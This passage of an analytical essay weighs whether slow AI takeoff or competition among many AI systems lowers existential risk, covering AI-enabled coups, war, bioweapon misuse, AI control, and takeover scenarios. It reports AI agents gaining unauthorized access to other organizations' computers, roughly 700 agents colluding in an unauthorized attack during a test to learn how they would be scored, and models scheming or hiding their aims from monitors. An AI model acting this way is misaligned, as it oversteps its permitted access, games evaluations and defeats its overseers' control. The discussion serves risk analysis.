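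People who want to seize a country today need soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the government running. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders or join a coup. If AI systems do these jobs, a handful of people might control an army that never refuses orders. Their attempt to seize power could also end in an AI takeover, because people who hurriedly give AI systems command of the army may discover too late that the systems have other aims.

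Such a dictatorship might not be permanent. Bostrom classed even a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade as a disaster from which humanity could recover. Many dictatorships have ended after the ruler died, the army changed sides or a foreign power invaded. Loyal AI forces could prevent an army from changing sides and might enforce a dead ruler's instructions or install a chosen successor. Other countries could still defeat the regime as long as they were strong enough.

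Distribution between countries therefore lowers this risk. If each of ten powerful states had a 20% chance of falling to a permanent dictatorship, and the chances were independent, the probability that all ten would fall would be about one in ten million. The chances would not be independent, because a method of seizing power that works in one country may work in others, and a dictator might conquer neighbouring states. Still, the risk is much lower than if one state had all the advanced AI and only one government had to fall.

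It also matters who controls AI within each country. Having ten equally strong states does little to protect their citizens if one person in each state commands all its AI systems. Making powerful AI available to everyone could increase the number of groups able to attempt a coup, since a few people might disrupt communications or the electricity supply at a critical moment. But it would also give defenders better tools. A fast takeoff is probably more dangerous than a slow one, because one group may gain a large lead before courts and parliaments can respond. A slow takeoff gives legislators time to keep humans in the chain of command, but a government can also use that time to replace its soldiers with AI one unit at a time without causing much alarm.

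### War between great powers

States that remain evenly matched may go to war. Bostrom examined this danger for molecular nanotechnology, the construction of microscopic machines that could copy themselves, and not for AI. He relied on an earlier argument that two roughly equal rivals would each have reason to build more weapons whatever the other did and, in a crisis, to attack first. He noted that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

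AI could create the second kind of instability if it enabled one country to destroy most of another's nuclear weapons before they were launched. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state loses 100 if its rival attacks first, 40 if it attacks first itself, and nothing if neither attacks. It does better to attack if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to attack. If AI makes a first strike so effective that the attacker loses only 10, that threshold falls to 10%. The rival faces the same calculation, so each has more reason to suspect the other.

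Bostrom thought a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential catastrophe, but that an all-out war between the United States and Russia might be, because it could cause civilization to collapse and nobody knew how severe its effects on the climate would be. AI adds to this risk only if it makes a war on that scale more likely or recovery from it harder. It could also reduce the risk, for instance by helping states verify that rivals are keeping to arms agreements.

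A fast takeoff makes war more tempting for a state that expects to fall permanently behind within months. In a slow takeoff, such fears may be less urgent, but they last longer. The distribution of power also has mixed effects. If one country has an overwhelming lead, others may surrender without a fight, though they may also attack before the lead is complete. If many countries are equally strong, none can expect an easy victory, but more pairs of them might come into conflict: ten powers form forty-five pairs, while two form only one. Anyone who argues that a balance of power makes AI safe has to account for the risk of war between those powers.

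### Mass-casualty misuse

Individuals and small groups could cause a catastrophe without controlling a state, for instance with the AI-assisted biological weapons that Swoboda and colleagues mention. Bostrom worried about engineered viruses long before AI could help anyone make them. He cited Australian researchers who were trying to develop a contraceptive for mice and accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. They published the work, which he took as a sign of how hard it would be to keep dangerous knowledge secret.

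AI might give such knowledge to people who could not have used a scientific paper. Kasirzadeh cites experiments in which a drug-discovery company tested whether its software could design toxic compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. The experiments suggest that AI can make the design stage easier. An attacker still has to produce and spread the weapon, and killing enough people to end civilization is far harder than killing thousands.

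Wide distribution is most dangerous in these scenarios. If everyone with access to a sufficiently capable AI system had a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it to cause a global catastrophe, the annual risk would be about 0.01% with 100 users and 9.5% with 100,000. Over ten years, the risk with 100,000 users would be about 63%. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that people act independently and that defences never improve. The checks that rival states impose on one another may not prevent such attacks, because fear of retaliation does not deter a lone attacker who wants to die with everyone else.

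Defenders would also have AI and could use it to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. Bostrom expected medicine to improve but saw no guarantee that defence would always keep pace with attack. The speed of the takeoff matters mainly because it affects whether defence keeps pace. Slower progress lowers the danger if laboratories and health services prepare their defences before many people can make a weapon. If dangerous systems spread widely first, a long takeoff gives attackers more years to try.

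## Does slower progress leave time to correct mistakes?

People usually learn to handle a dangerous technology by making mistakes that they survive. A slow takeoff might let them do the same with AI, which is the best reason to think that speed matters to existential risk. This reasoning combines four claims:

1. There is an interval in which AI systems are capable enough to teach people about the danger but too weak to cause a catastrophe.
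2. Failures show during that interval.
3. What people learn from weaker systems still applies to stronger ones.
4. Developers and governments act on what they learn.

A slow takeoff would give people time to correct mistakes, and having more time may make them more likely to do so. But they could also go twenty years without learning anything useful, or learn a great deal and ignore it.

### How long the interval might be

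In *AI Risk Again*, Hanson (2023) uses economic history to estimate the speed of an AI transition. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. If past trends continue, he expects it to enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries, probably because of AI, after which it may double every few months. The transition would last roughly a decade, which he thinks is plenty of time for the ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal alignment problems.

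Hanson's estimate of a decade comes from a pattern with only three earlier cases: the rise of humans, farming and industry. It also covers how long the whole economy takes to change. As Kokotajlo argued about GDP, people might lose their ability to reduce the risk well before growth speeds up. If that happened two years into the transition, the remaining eight years would not help them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect even slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their 2025 essay of the same name, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. Their argument concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. They looked at about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still rely on simple statistical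 methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to predict how a more complex model will behave outside the laboratory. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because engineers had to expand road tests gradually for safety.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, replied that the most eager users determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures include people who use AI only occasionally. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that when 40% of American adults were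 using generative AI, its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

The group makes a stronger point about AI companies, which can use their newest systems immediately and are free of most of the rules that slow down hospitals. If those systems do AI research, a company might move from a fairly harmless system to a dangerous one before hospitals have adopted the harmless one. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the risks come mainly from deployment, so the pace of research matters less. That is convincing for a faulty medical tool, which can hurt patients only once doctors use it, but less so for a system that a company uses internally to design its successors.

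Both sides expect progress to be continuous. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote together for Asterisk in 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect it to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a slow transformation may still be unlike earlier ones. Gradual effects alone therefore do not show that familiar remedies will work.

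Developers might be able to slow the takeoff by building AI sooner. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning behind this strategy, which is favoured by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. If developers wait, unused computing power may accumulate, and a later system could use it all at once. On this view, time during the takeoff is also more valuable than time before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and legislators can respond to AI that already exists.

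A commenter on the essay objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies can choose only whether to accelerate now. He compared two worlds. In the first, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so acceleration reduces humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the second, unused computing power matters a lot and alignment is merely tricky, so acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, acceleration raises the overall chance from 3% to 25%. These figures are guesses, and the gain depends on the assumption that acceleration would make survival ten times as likely in the second world.

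### Whether failures show in time

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that takeoff speed affects who works on alignment. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people who already worry about existential risk have to do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in systems that cannot threaten humanity, and companies work on those problems to build better products.

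Shlegeris expected companies to adopt the simple versions of some safety methods without any persuasion. For example, a company that already uses AI to answer questions would use it to help check the answers of its next system. But he feared that companies would not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. He advised researchers worried about existential risk to predict which parts of the problem industry would neglect, and to work on those.

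Commenters on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to Hanson's essay, questioned his confidence in ordinary testing. One pointed out that serious faults in ordinary software can stay hidden for years. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went unnoticed for about two years. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used program for recording what computer systems do, went unnoticed for about seven. A fault that took that long to find would stay hidden for most of Hanson's decade. Another commenter added that many of the best methods for testing ordinary software are hard to apply to machine-learning models.

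Engineers found and repaired the Heartbleed and Log4Shell vulnerabilities, and the world survived the damage. Another participant in the discussion argued that businesses track revenue closely and would soon investigate if unhappy customers started leaving. The reply was that companies reliably fix only faults whose effect on revenue they can measure, and that an AI planning a takeover would have no reason to upset customers before it succeeded.

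Concealment is the hardest case for any form of testing. Hanson considered the possibility that an AI system would hide its intentions until it was too late, but thought it far removed from experience. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the institute Yudkowsky founded, was less confident. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, he suggested that systems too weak to take over the world might not think about doing so, because thinking about it would not further their goals. The first system able to take over might then also be the first to scheme seriously, though Harms thought it might equally well resemble its predecessors. If it did not, years of watching weaker systems would not reveal its scheming, because those systems would have nothing to hide.

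But AI systems may be able to scheme long before they can succeed, and in that case the speed of progress matters a great deal. Suppose they start to scheme when they have a quarter of the capability they need to take over. People would then have two years to catch clumsy attempts if capability doubles every year, but only two months if it doubles every month.

### The "only one try" argument

Even when people have seen failures and found remedies, the remedies may not work on a more capable system. Engineers normally solve hard problems by learning from failure, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence because nobody would survive a failed attempt.

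Collier objected in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book, that this argument relies on the unstated claim that present AI systems are too different from a superintelligence for people to learn anything useful by studying them. She thought that people will have more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

Harms replied with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth that people detect late. They already know a lot about spacecraft, and all of it is relevant, but they have only one chance to deflect the asteroid because a miss would kill everyone. He agreed that a long period with weaker AI systems would help, as long as it did not make people complacent. He compared it to a video game in which players practise on weak enemies before they face the strongest one. He thought people would still have only one try at the dangerous task after practising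 on an easier one.

Harms is right that people cannot retry after an irreversible failure, however slowly AI develops. But this doesn't determine how likely the failure is. A surgeon's first unsupervised operation is also the only try for that patient, yet most patients survive because the surgeon's training resembled the operation. The risk from AI likewise depends on how closely practice with weaker systems resembles handling one that could cause an irreversible failure.

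Collier pressed this point in the discussion below Harms's reply. She said there was a strong argument that gradual progress might keep people safe, though she did not claim it definitely would. She argued that Yudkowsky and Soares needed to show that every present method must fail. In their main story, an AI system called Sable spends sixteen hours thinking overnight and works out how to get round its restrictions. Collier asked why lessons from earlier systems would not help to contain Sable if its abilities were only a stronger version of theirs.

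One defender of the book answered that earlier versions of Sable had similar ideas but were not clever enough to carry them out. Another described how a small change could defeat a safeguard without any jump in ability. If an AI system develops a sense of humour and begins to use sarcasm, a simple monitoring program that takes all its thoughts literally may misunderstand them. Collier replied that many supervision methods had worked well, though she accepted that people would have less room for error as systems improved. She also complained that the book calls safeguards "shallow" and AI capabilities "deep" without explaining how to tell which safeguards are shallow.

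Dividing progress into small steps does not automatically make it safer. Suppose developers build thirty systems in succession, each capable of causing a catastrophe, and the safeguards on each have a 2% chance of failing. The chance that at least one set fails is about 45%. If people can repair nine failures in ten before the damage becomes permanent, the chance of a catastrophe falls to about 6%. These figures are invented, but they show that a slow takeoff is much more valuable if it makes failures repairable.

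People are more likely to correct mistakes if they have capable AI systems of their own. In her exchange with Harms, Collier credited Shlegeris with the related point that AI will keep improving until someone builds a superintelligence, so the world will probably be quite different by then. If systems about as capable as human researchers exist for several years first, people could study how they become misaligned, use many of them for alignment research, and have them monitor stronger systems. People would have almost none of these options if a superintelligence appeared next month.

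Some developers hope to use each generation of AI to help align the next. The essay reconstructing OpenAI's strategy says this may work because building an AI system that helps with alignment research is easier than solving alignment directly, and judging good research is easier than producing it. The plan depends on small steps in capability even more than on calendar time, since an assistant is most useful when the next system is only slightly more capable. A commenter on the essay doubted that people could keep judging the results, because once AI systems are more intelligent than their examiners, the examiners have to ask questions they can't answer themselves.

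Narayanan and Kapoor put less weight on alignment and want people to keep control of AI systems by other means, such as auditing them before release and monitoring them in use. The AI Futures Project agrees that such control is important while systems are close to human level, because it gives people time to find a better solution, but doubts that it would be enough against much more capable systems. Ordinary computer security treats some programs, such as spam filters, as fully trustworthy. An intelligence agency cannot trust its employees in this way, so it checks whether they are spies even if its computer security is excellent.

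### Acting on warnings

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that slowness alone is enough. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they explain that their argument that AI will affect jobs slowly depends on how fast AI spreads, while their argument about misuse depends on resilience, society's ability to withstand and respond to harm. They warn that governments must invest heavily in resilience or may later be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

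Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate resilience with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. They prefer email filters, safer browsers and user training to building AI that refuses to write such emails, because the same skill has many legitimate uses. If one of these defences fails, the others can still protect people.

History gives them some support. The journalist Derek Thompson summarizes their view that new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as American meatpacking and coal mining did. But those industries could cause many deaths during that period without threatening humanity's survival. The pattern is good evidence that societies eventually respond to visible, repeated harm, but much weaker evidence about how they would handle a harm that could happen only once.

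Hanson thinks people should mostly wait for concrete problems. He points out that nobody in 1500 could have done much to work out how to control twentieth-century weapons or organizations. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he allowed that some problems might be exceptions, but thought that those who want early action have to show that AI is one of them. Early action can also do harm. Hanson argues that rules inspired by nightmare scenarios have kept nuclear power from achieving most of its potential. He also argues that people have wrongly feared an imminent explosion of automation about every thirty years since the 1930s.

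Waiting is reasonable if people can respond faster than the danger grows. If a danger doubles every three months and governments need two years to pass and enforce a law, the danger will be 256 times as large by the time the law takes effect. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument using the early weeks of COVID-19, when some people thought a pandemic was too speculative to plan for because the virus had not yet spread widely outside China. People who waited until they were certain missed the period when preparation would have helped most.

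People may also keep using a system they know is misaligned, because it is aligned enough to be useful. If an AI system saves a company $100 million a year and its faults cost $5 million, the company has good reason to keep it. Engineers will probably fix the faults that customers notice, which makes the system more profitable and gives the company less reason to look for other faults. Adamczewski's newsletter commentator had already raised this worry about obvious faults that are hard to fix.

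The AI Futures Project gives the example of a chatbot on a major social network that produced hours of extremist and abusive messages after an update. The failure was obvious and the company responded quickly, as optimists would expect, by briefly taking the chatbot offline. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system prone to taking instructions too literally would fail earlier tests and never reach important uses. The AI Futures Project thinks this chatbot was such a system, yet it reached millions of people, who went on relying on it for facts after the company restored it.

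Harms thinks developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, but none blatant enough to make most developers change course. Some warnings became harder to ignore in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to other organizations' computers without permission. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares OpenAI's newest models for release, and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

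OpenAI announced a much broader pause in September. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters (2026) then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

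This is better evidence of how companies respond to danger than their refusal to join the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because here they were responding to specific failures. They noticed the failures, stopped some of their work and, in OpenAI's case, gave up a planned release, which supports the view that visible failures lead to correction. But OpenAI announced its broader pause within a month of restarting its largest run, so the earlier measures had evidently not been enough. The failures were also conspicuous and did limited damage, so we cannot infer from them whether a company would stop for an ambiguous warning, or for a fault that a system was actively hiding.

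Companies also may not always be willing to pause. Semafor reported in February 2026 (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still paused some training that summer, but the policy makes a longer pause less likely when rivals are close behind, even if there is plenty of time before AI becomes dangerous.

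In *Trump vows to never "stifle" AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), the Associated Press reported that President Trump had promised not to hold back AI development, days after he said that the country would not be "putting on brakes". For now, a company that sees a reason to slow down cannot count on the American government to make its American rivals slow down too. Trump could change his mind after a worse incident, and other governments may act differently.

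### How much extra time is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe would be 20% if people had no chance to correct mistakes, and that correction removes this risk if all four claims hold, but not otherwise. Suppose the claims about the interval, visible failures and transferable lessons each have a 95% chance of being true, given the ones before, and the claim that people act has a 30% chance. The risk then falls to about 15%. An even slower takeoff that raised the chance of a sufficient interval from 95% to 99% would reduce the risk by only another 0.2 percentage points. Doubling the chance that people act, from 30% to 60%, would instead reduce it to about 10%.

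If the takeoff might last only weeks, lack of time could be the main obstacle to correcting mistakes, and slowing it down would be extremely valuable. Extending it from two weeks to five years would give researchers time to run experiments and governments time to pass laws. Extending it from thirty years to sixty would probably help much less, unless the extra decades also changed what people are willing to do.

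Slower progress reduces the risk most when AI systems fail visibly, the damage is repairable, and those in charge can stop without serious loss. It helps much less against a system that behaves well until it can take over. In gradual disempowerment, people may see nothing that looks like a failure, because each time AI replaces a person, the change may save money and work as intended. They would have time to change course, but they would first have to agree that something was wrong.

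## Do many competing AI systems keep one another in check?

Distribution might protect people even if they never agree that something is wrong. If many developers and states have capable AI systems, each has its own reasons to stop any other from taking control. A company, for example, will defend its computers against a rival's runaway system whether or not legislators have noticed the danger.

The founders of OpenAI relied on a version of this argument when they launched the company in 2015. They said that humanity can contain a Dr. Evil because most people are good, and that many AI systems would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. They were more afraid of a single AI a billion times as powerful as anything else. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected that both sides were discussing who would "use" such a system, as if it were an ordinary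 appliance. He thought people should celebrate if even Dr. Evil could use it, because that would mean somebody had learned to control a superintelligence.

His objection also applies to a world of many AI systems. Good people can contain bad ones because they outnumber them. If most AI systems pursue aims nobody intended, there is no well-behaved majority to contain them.

### Hanson's small ventures

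Hanson develops the argument further in *AI Risk Again*, starting from existing organizations. Leaders of companies, charities and governments often use their positions to gain at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. Hanson calls these gains "rents" and treats their size as a rough measure of how badly people control their organizations. Sometimes people lose control completely, as when officers seize a government. But he thinks competition keeps the rents tolerable, even though a large organization is already a kind of "super-intelligence" compared with any one person.

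AI ventures might be harder to control, because they would be faster and more capable than their human owners and have less in common with them. Hanson thinks people could tolerate rents two or four times as high as today's. If leaders now take 10% of what an organization produces, quadrupling that share would still leave the owners 60%, in an economy that might double every few months. Some ventures would occasionally suffer the equivalent of a coup, but if each was only a small part of the world, humans as a whole would do fine.

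Hanson does not show that the increase would stop at a factor of four. With the same invented starting figure, a tenfold increase would leave the owners nothing. He also says people culturally distant from leaders, such as the poor, usually pay higher rents, and AI systems could be more distant from all of us than any human leader is.

Small losses can also add up. If AI systems seized 1% of human-owned ventures each year, and people neither recovered them nor founded new ones, people would own only about 37% of the original ventures after a century. In an economy that doubled every three months, a century's growth at today's pace would take about twenty months, and coups might speed up too. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on people founding or buying new ventures at least as fast as they lose old ones.

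### The exchange with Shapira

The entrepreneur Liron Shapira replied to Hanson in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). He accepted that large organizations are superintelligent in a sense, but he expected AI to far surpass them. He imagined a system more intelligent than a team of a hundred people like the mathematician John von Neumann, all thinking a hundred times faster than normal. He thought experience with human organizations would be of little help in controlling such a system. It would not need a place in the existing economy, because it could build its own, and it would easily solve the coordination problems that hamper large companies.

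Shapira also objected to Hanson's use of economic trends. To find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth, we would study the explosion and its effects, not how long earlier economic transitions took. The example shows that a trend can be irrelevant to a catastrophe. But AI ventures, unlike a bomb, have competitors and customers, so economic history may be more relevant to them.

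In *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, a page collecting his posts on the forum LessWrong, Hanson answered that Shapira kept invoking a single dominant AI. He argued that such a system exists only after it has outgrown all the others, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth.

Hanson is right about this. At some stage the future leader is only slightly better than its rivals, and Shapira's team of von Neumanns does not yet exist. Another participant replied that ordinary carelessness could explain the owners' failure. Companies had no good way to measure dangerous abilities and no automatic means of stopping training when a model crossed a limit. Even if a company did stop training, its managers might decide to resume, or an impatient employee might take the method to a less cautious company.

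That description is now partly out of date, because OpenAI's own tests led it to shelve a model in September 2026. The point about the impatient employee still matters, and it has mixed implications for Hanson's view. If methods leak, one company is less likely to get far ahead, but a cautious company cannot keep a dangerous method out of use.

The exchange leaves open what happens if Hanson is right about early growth. Shapira thought that if people ever lived alongside superhuman AI without being killed, his most important claims would already be wrong, so he had little to say about a world where a thousand ventures become superhuman together. Hanson expects people to prosper in that world, but his argument against one venture racing ahead of the rest does not by itself show that they would.

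### What the balance requires

Competition among AI systems would keep existential risk low if all of the following were true:

1. Rivals stay close in ability.
2. They do not combine against people.
3. Their failures happen separately.
4. Defence keeps up with attack.
5. The balance protects people even when they are not a major power in it.

Some of these conditions can fail without causing a catastrophe. For instance, people might survive a world with one dominant developer if its systems were aligned. But a sceptic who relies on competition alone needs all five to hold.

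### How close the leading developers are

Hanson attributes Engelbart's failure to the fact that useful tools depend on many people's small insights. That is also a reason to expect rivals to stay close in capability. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he reasons similarly about intelligence, which he thinks consists of many tools, most of them useful only for particular tasks.

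Recent evidence fits this expectation. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of AI capability. In 2026 it found that the lead on this index had changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson reported in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by about four months. No company has so far turned an early lead into a lasting monopoly on capable AI.

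These figures are less reassuring if AI starts improving much faster. By Kokotajlo's formula, a four-month lead makes the leader about 1.3 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. The figures also cover only models that outsiders can test. A company might use a better system internally for months, perhaps to design its successor, without affecting any public ranking.

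Two developers with equally good models may also have very unequal power. If one has ten times the computing power of the other, it can run ten times as many copies. Someone who downloads an open model onto a laptop doesn't get a data centre to run it on, so ordinary users may be more than four months behind the largest companies even if their models are only four months behind.

Hanson's argument also depends on each venture being small, but equally capable rivals can all be large. Zachary Pruckowski, commenting on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, pointed out that most of the software people use comes from a few suppliers. For example, there are three to five major web browsers and about as many search engines and smartphone families. He thought one AI would probably win at least 40% of the market and might win 80%. Even if five developers shared the market equally, a coup among one developer's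 systems could affect a fifth of the world's AI. Hanson might reply that he means the thousands of businesses that use AI, but many of them may run the same model.

### Whether rivals would combine

Kokotajlo predicted that a coalition of AI systems would firmly control the world's future well before a possible "singularity" around 2030. Hanson could believe that AI systems would become powerful, but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against people. He rejected a comparison between people in an AI world and horses in a human world, because horses coordinate badly compared with humans and did not build humans or raise them in a society where each human began by serving a particular horse.

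Kokotajlo replied that horses lost partly because they were bad at coordination, and that humans would be bad at it compared with AI systems. He agreed that building the systems gives people a huge advantage, but only if they use it to solve alignment or limit what the systems can do.

He then imagined European explorers in 1500 discovering Atlantis, an island empire with the technology of ancient Greece. Its religion allows people to use European guns but forbids them to understand how the guns work. The Atlanteans have no hope of catching up, and Kokotajlo thought people would be in a similar position if they could use inventions made by AI systems but could no longer contribute to leading research. The comparison fits a late stage of the takeoff, but not the earlier stages, when people still do much of the research and choose what the systems are for.

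AI systems might side with one another even if their aims differed. In *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, a discussion of another of Hanson's essays, Kokotajlo supposed that alignment remained unsolved and AI systems therefore wanted systematically different things from people. In that case, all but one of the AI systems might ally with people to defeat the remaining one, but the winners would then have to choose their next victim. Meanwhile, AI systems would be gaining power relative to people. He thought the AI systems would find it natural to unite against humans, as rival colonial powers did against native peoples.

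This reasoning is not conclusive, because AI systems that defeated people could then turn on one another. In the earlier example, ten developers' systems each do 9% of the world's work and people do 10%. A system that fears being the next victim has good reason to keep people as an ally, since they have slightly more capacity than it does. That reason disappears as people's share shrinks. If they do only 0.1% of the work, they add almost nothing to an alliance, though their land and energy may still be worth taking.

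AI systems may also be able to act together more easily than people can. A developer can run a million copies of one model, all starting with the same aims. But systems from different developers may have little in common, and many would benefit from the property and contracts that a rebellion would disrupt. People could strengthen this incentive not to rebel while they still make the rules, for instance by rewarding systems that expose a conspiracy.

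In August 2026, METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, published some evidence on coordination from its investigation of an incident that July. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorization during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had intended to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test would score them.

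The incident shows that a large group of AI agents can cooperate on something their developer has forbidden, even when the developer has tried to keep them apart. If any of the other 500 or so raised an alarm, that did not prevent the attack. But all the agents came from one developer and were in the same evaluation, so the incident is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate. It also does not show that the agents wanted power over people. Hanson could reasonably describe it as a failure within one venture that the rest of the world survived.

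### Whether failures are separate

A portfolio is safer than a single investment only if its investments do not all fail together. Suppose there are a thousand equally large AI ventures, each with a 1% chance of a coup in any year. If the coups are independent, people lose about ten ventures in a typical year and can probably replace them. If the ventures instead share a hidden fault that a single event would trigger in all of them, people have a 1% chance each year of losing everything and otherwise lose nothing. The average yearly loss is the same in both cases, but with the shared fault, the chance of losing everything within fifty years is about 40%.

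Ordinary software systems already share faults. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* pointed out that the Heartbleed flaw affected internet telephones, the game World of Warcraft, the payment company Stripe and Wikipedia. These had little else in common, but they all depended on encryption software maintained by only one or two people. The Log4Shell flaw likewise affected nearly every cloud-computing provider.

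AI systems can have the same faults even when their developers share no software, because the developers train on much of the same public text, use similar methods, and hire staff from one another. A training method that causes models to hide their aims at one company may do the same at others. Copying is one of the main reasons rivals stay close in capability, so evidence that no developer can keep a large lead is also a reason to expect them to make the same mistakes.

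The overlap is only partial. Companies use different safety methods, and a failure in one company's model can warn other companies to check theirs. Governments could encourage these checks by requiring developers to report failures. A balance among developers with different methods and separate infrastructure would protect people much better than a balance among the same number of developers using copies of one design.

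### Whether defence keeps up

OpenAI's founders expected many good AI systems to overpower a few bad ones. Whether they could depends on how much AI capacity it takes to stop an attack compared with launching one. Suppose attackers control 1% of the world's AI capacity and defenders control the other 99%. The defenders can use 99 times as much capacity to stop each attack as the attackers use to launch it. That is plenty if stopping an attack takes ten times as much capacity as launching it, but not if it takes a thousand times as much.

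The ratio probably differs greatly between kinds of attack. When a company repairs a software flaw, it can send the repair to millions of customers at little extra cost, so defence benefits from scale. Protecting people from an engineered disease may require vaccines, clean air and medical care for billions. Attackers need to find only one weakness, and wide access to AI lets more of them look for it. Against nuclear weapons, states have mostly relied on the threat of retaliation rather than on stopping missiles, and that threat would not deter every attacker.

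Unlike most attackers, defenders can inspect data centres, control the sale of dangerous materials, and test their defences openly for years. If they get access to new AI systems before the public does, they can also repair weaknesses before most attackers can exploit them. But many defenders may neglect these measures, because each bears the cost of protecting its own systems while others share the benefit. So even if friendly groups have more capable AI, it helps only if somebody uses it for defence.

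### Whether the balance protects people

Even if AI systems restrained one another, they would not necessarily protect people. A balance of power protects its members because each can resist or find allies. Prussia, Russia and Austria divided Poland between 1772 and 1795, partly so that none would gain too much over the others. By contrast, the great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839 because none wanted a rival to control it. A weak country can do well among strong rivals, but its safety may depend on what they want from it.

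Hanson's comparison with organizations has a similar problem. People today survive among companies and governments far more capable than any individual. But those organizations consist of people, sell to people and need people's work, as Kulveit and colleagues pointed out. The organizations' good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how ventures run entirely by AI would behave, especially if those ventures trade mainly with one another.

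People could still have power as owners. Someone who owns shares in a thousand AI ventures would get richer as they grew, without having to work for any of them. This would make Hanson's comparison much more convincing, because the ventures would have human owners to satisfy even if they had no human staff. But the shares are valuable only while courts enforce ownership, and AI systems may eventually run the courts and police as well.

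Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* that competition among many systems could cause human extinction. In his main story, companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, and then let it replace the managers. The most automated companies work fastest and trade mostly with one another, forming what he calls a "production web". Profits rise, but boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving human interests. By the time people are sure the companies are not doing so, everyone depends on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

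This outcome does not depend on any one company. If a company refuses to automate, a competitor takes over its business. The companies do restrain one another, but they punish one another more reliably for being slow than for harming people.

The same can happen when every AI system does what its owners want. Suppose each of ten companies can gain 10 by replacing its human managers, but each replacement also does damage that costs every company's owners 2. A company gains 8 by going ahead, whatever the others do, so all ten go ahead. Each then gains 10 and suffers 20 in damage, so all the owners are worse off than if no company had gone ahead. With only two companies, each would gain 10 and suffer only 4, so in this example adding competitors turns a benefit into a loss.

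Owners who could see that their companies were depleting the planet's oxygen would have good reason to agree on a limit, and aligned AI systems could help them negotiate and monitor it. Critch's ending is therefore hard to accept unless the AI systems are misaligned, people do not understand the damage, or they cannot organize a response. Governments have often restricted pollution even when companies profited from it. They have had much more trouble when the damage crossed borders, because a country with strict rules might lose business to one without them.

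A limit on all AI companies would also need someone to enforce it. Rival states could enforce it together by inspecting one another's data centres and cutting off trade with any state that cheated. If they gave the job to a single authority instead, it would need enough power to overrule every AI company. People would then depend on that authority's aims and on their own ability to replace its leaders.

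## Debates and surveys in which the two questions were mixed

People who argue in public about AI risk seldom say whether they think extra time or rival AI systems would keep people safe, or why. Readers then have to guess what a claim about takeoff speed implies about the risk, and sometimes guess wrong.

### Katja Grace's counterarguments

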